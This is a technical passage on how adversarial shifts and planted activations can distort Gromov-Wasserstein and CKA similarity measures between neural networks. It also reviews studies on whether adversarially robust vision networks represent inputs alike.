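Trimming protects against an adversary who replaces a few activations, but another adversary might move all of them slightly. Adversarial inputs can do this. They are images or texts with small changes, often too small for a person to notice, meant to make a network give a wrong answer.

### Moving every activation slightly

If an adversary moves each of one network's activations by at most δ, the distance between any two of them changes by at most 2δ, by the triangle inequality. Matching every activation with its own shifted copy therefore gives no distortion above 2δ, so with plain distances (q = 1) the GW distance between the original and shifted clouds is at most 2δ. Because GW also obeys the triangle inequality, the GW distance to any other network changes by at most 2δ, or 4δ if the adversary shifts both networks. The Wasserstein bound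 from Peyré, also used in *Distance-Matrix Wasserstein Statistics for Scalable Gromov-Wasserstein Learning* (Xu and Wu, 2026), is more general because a few activations can move further if the others move less.

An adversary can come close to this limit. Suppose half the activations lie at one point and half at another. Moving each group δ away from the other increases the distance between them by 2δ. With p = 2, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the original and shifted clouds is 1.41δ.

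Random shifts do much less damage than adversarial ones. In a layer with many neurons, random shifts to two activations are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the line between the activations. If two activations are 10 apart and each moves by 1 in a random direction, their distance grows only to about √102, or 10.1. An adversary can increase it to 12 by moving them directly apart. Tests with random noise are therefore weak evidence about the worst case.

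For squared distances, the bound also depends on the diameter D, the largest distance in the clean cloud. If a distance d becomes d′, then

|d′² − d²| = |d′ − d| · (d′ + d) ≤ 2δ · (2D + 2δ) = 4δ(D + δ).

With D = 10 and δ = 0.1, the GW distance can change by at most 0.2 for plain distances (2 percent of the largest distance) and 4.04 for squared ones (4 percent of the largest squared distance). With p = 2, the bound can use the root mean square distance instead of D, which makes it tighter if the cloud contains an outlier. For example, if one activation in 1,000 lies 300 from the others, which are about 1 apart, D is 300 but the root mean square distance is about 13.

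Trimming adds little protection here, because the damage is spread across many points. In the example with two groups, trimming 1 percent lowers the GW distance from 1.41δ to 1.40δ, and trimming 10 percent lowers it to 1.26δ. The contamination guarantee from Gong and colleagues doesn't apply either, since the adversary has changed every activation. But trimming does no harm, because with plain distances, shifting one network's activations by at most δ changes the partial distance by at most 2(1 − ε)δ.

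### Small shifts and the matching

The stability guarantee is weaker for the matching than for the distance. A shift of one network changes the root of every matching's cost by at most 2δ, so the correct matching is guaranteed to remain the best only if the root of its cost is more than 4δ below that of every other candidate.

In the example of two triangles with sides 3, 4 and 5, the correct matching has cost 0 and the next-best one-to-one matching has cost 4/9, whose square root is 0.67. The correct matching is guaranteed to remain the best for any δ below 0.17. At a δ of about 0.29, an adversary can make the sides of length 3 and 4 in one triangle both about 3.5. With a slightly larger shift, the best matching swaps two of the three inputs. The GW distance is then only about 0.33, which is small compared with the sides. Real clouds often contain near-duplicates, which reduce the guaranteed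 range of δ almost to zero.

The square-root bound that Li and Chen prove for the entropic matching weakens for some regularizers that produce sharp matchings. Tsallis regularizers, which can set entries of the matching to exactly zero, have a power α, and when α is above 2, the square root becomes an α-th root. With α = 4, the adversary's shift must shrink 10,000-fold for the bound to fall tenfold.

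### How a small input change becomes a large shift

All these bounds use the shift inside the layer, which can be much larger than the change to the input. If each of ten layers doubles the change it receives, the change after the last layer is 1,024 times the original.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) measured this growth in image classifiers. The study compared clean images with altered copies and recorded how much the difference between their activations grew from each layer to the next. Some alterations were harmless transformations, which set the normal range for each layer, and others were attacks. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, growth exceeded the normal range in at least one layer for 87.5 percent of the attacked images and 3.6 percent of the harmlessly altered ones. For the attacked images, the largest jump accounted for 70 percent of the total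 growth on average. An attack that barely changes the GW distance at one layer may therefore change it considerably at the next.

If the adversary attacks only ten of 1,000 images, the result resembles replacement, and trimming can help. However, a successful attack may move a cat's activation into the cluster of dogs, where it is not a distant outlier. If the other network still places that image among the cats, its distances to the other images differ between the two networks, and trimming can remove it. If the attack moves the image into the dog cluster in both networks, those distances may be similar, and the image can stay in the matching.

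*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) uses GW to detect attacks. Its detector compares an image's neighbourhood in a classifier's activations with its neighbourhood in a second space, where each pixel value is rounded to a nearby prime number. A secret key determines whether to round up or down, so 38 becomes either 41 or 37. A separate classifier then uses six features, four of which are GW distances, to flag attacks.

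Kaul and colleagues prove an upper limit on the GW distance between a clean image's two neighbourhoods. The limit depends only on the sizes of the neighbourhoods, so it would hold for any two neighbourhoods that small, even if their shapes differed. They also report that their detector works well even against adversaries who adapt to it. These adversaries have to fool the whole detector, so this is only indirect evidence about how easily someone could manipulate GW itself.

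### Planting points that make two networks look alike

An adversary who replaces activations can also make the GW distance too small. Suppose two networks process 970 photographs of cats and 30 of ships, and each category forms a tight cluster. The clusters are 10 apart in network A and 16 apart in network B. With plain distances and p = 2, the clean GW distance is 1.45. The adversary may replace ten activations in each network, and we trim 1 percent, which equals the contamination level.

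| What replaces ten of the ships in each network | Partial GW distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.18 |
| A new cluster, 5 from the cats in both networks | 0.84 |
| A copy of the other network's ship cluster | 0 |

To reach 0, the adversary plants ten activations in A at distance 16 from the cats, on the opposite side from the ships. In B, the planted activations lie at distance 10 from the cats, again on the opposite side from the ships. Each network now contains 970 cats, plus one group at distance 10 from them and another at distance 16, with the two groups 26 apart. These match perfectly if each group contributes ten activations. This leaves ten genuine ships in each network, so trimming removes those and keeps the planted activations.

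The inequality that Gong and colleagues prove for joining partial matchings limits how much disagreement the adversary can hide. The adversary can hide a disagreement about a share of the inputs up to the sum of the trimmed fraction and the two networks' contaminated fractions. In this example, the sum is 3 percent, exactly the share of ships. The sum reaches 100 percent at the one-third breakdown point.

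If the adversary can reach only one network, the sum is 2 percent. Planting a copy of B's ships in A then lowers the distance only to 0.84 instead of 0, and the breakdown point rises from one third to one half, so comparing a suspect network with a trusted one is safer than comparing two suspect ones. To carry out the copying attack, the adversary must also know the other network's geometry, while planting the same new cluster in both networks requires only access to them.

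By the same sum, if we set ε too high and trim 2 percent when the contamination is 1 percent in each network, the adversary can hide a disagreement about 4 percent of the inputs. Setting ε too low is riskier, because an adversary who knows the trimmed fraction can raise the distance without limit by contaminating slightly more than that fraction. Choosing ε from the bend in the cost curve is also unsafe, because the adversary can place the replacements at gradually increasing distances so that the curve has no clear bend.

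The planted activations can be copies of existing ones, which a filter that looks for activations in unusual places would miss. Chhoa and colleagues consider a cloud with half its mass at each of two points, a distance d apart, and compare it with a single point. If an adversary replaces 10 percent of the cloud with copies of one of the two points, the weights become 55 and 45 percent. With p = 2, the ordinary GW distance changes by about 0.0035d, which is a small fraction of d but grows without bound as d increases.

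### Whether robust networks are more alike

Adversarial training adds adversarial inputs to a network's training data so that small changes to an input affect the network's answers less. Researchers have asked whether it also makes separately trained networks more alike.

In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) tested whether changes to an image that barely affect one network's representation also barely affect another's. For each image, they started from random noise and adjusted it until one network represented it almost exactly like the original. They then gave the originals and the adjusted images to the other network and computed CKA between its two sets of activations. A score near 1 means the other network also represents the two sets in nearly the same way. In a harsher version, they adjusted the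 images so that their representations matched the originals' in one network and differed as much as possible in the other. The table shows results for ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with a range where the score depends on which network is the reference.

| Training of the two networks | CKA between them on ordinary images | Shared invariance | Shared invariance, harsher version |
|---|---|---|---|
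| Both ordinary | 0.97 | 0.56–0.61 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Both adversarial | 0.94 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.08–0.10 |
| One of each | 0.54 | 0.41–0.51 | 0.05–0.07 |

The two ordinary networks have the highest CKA but share far fewer invariances than the two adversarially trained ones. A high similarity score on ordinary images therefore doesn't show that two networks will respond alike to altered images. Even adversarial training offers almost no protection against images chosen to separate the networks.

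Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that robust networks for the same task learn similar representations, regardless of architecture or random initialization. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested this by comparing the penultimate layers of networks trained against attacks of increasing strength. They used four measures: CKA, Procrustes, the overlap between ten-nearest-neighbour lists, and Representation Topology Divergence, which compares the topology of two point clouds.

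On ImageNet1k, similarity rose with robustness. On ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only the neighbour measure correlated significantly with robustness, so the dataset mattered more than the measure. With images adjusted to match one network's representations, as in Nanda and colleagues' work, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets.

Networks with more similar representations did not agree more in their predictions. On ordinary images, robust networks agreed less often about the correct class than standard ones did. For the most robust ImageNet1k networks, CKA, Procrustes and the topological measure gave slightly higher similarity on images where two networks disagreed than on images where they agreed. Klabunde and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the final classification layer. Replacing it with a newly trained one raised agreement above that of standard networks, although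 accuracy and robustness fell somewhat.

None of these comparisons used GW. All four measures rely on the known pairing of inputs, so we can't tell from the results whether robust networks are easier to match without that pairing.

Other work suggests that robust networks resemble each other more than they resemble brains. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) examined nine adversarially trained networks. Those trained with similar methods had an average similarity to each other of 0.69. Their similarity to ordinary networks was much lower, and their similarity to recordings from macaque visual cortex was also low. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks. Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13 percent of the variance in accuracy under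 attack, and average similarity to human behaviour explained about 7 percent.

### Attacks on the similarity score itself

Researchers have attacked CKA directly by training a network to change the CKA score while keeping its answers. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) inserts a linear layer into a trained network. The layer initially copies its input, so the activations before and after it are identical. Further training penalizes CKA between the two while preserving performance. CKA fell below 0.7 with essentially no loss of accuracy. For comparison, separately trained ResNets in the same paper had an average CKA of 0.92 after a linear map aligned them.

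Davari and colleagues controlled the CKA scores between all pairs of layers in a CIFAR-10 classifier. The network's accuracy was 85.9 percent originally, 85.5 percent after they made all its layers look similar, and 85.4 percent after they made them look dissimilar. They could also make the table of scores form a picture of a Christmas tree or a carrot.

In the network with similar-looking layers, training had moved part of a single class far from the other activations, though no one had designed it to do so. Trimming can undo this kind of change if the group is smaller than the trimmed fraction. For comparison, a whole class makes up 10 percent of CIFAR-10.

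No published attack appears to optimise perturbations against the GW distance or the GW matching between two networks. Existing tests mostly use random damage, whereas an adversary would choose the perturbations that do the most harm. Kong and colleagues, for example, added 10 percent false connections to their graphs at random and repeated the test with five random seeds.

GW has no obvious defence against the methods used to manipulate CKA. Shifts that the next layer ignores can sharply lower CKA, and they also change the distances that GW compares. If someone who controls a network adds such a component to every activation, trimming cannot remove it. In a simple chain of layers, a researcher can remove it by applying the next layer's weights before measuring the distances. In a network with skip connections, several later layers may use the same activation, so the researcher would have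 to apply all of their weights.
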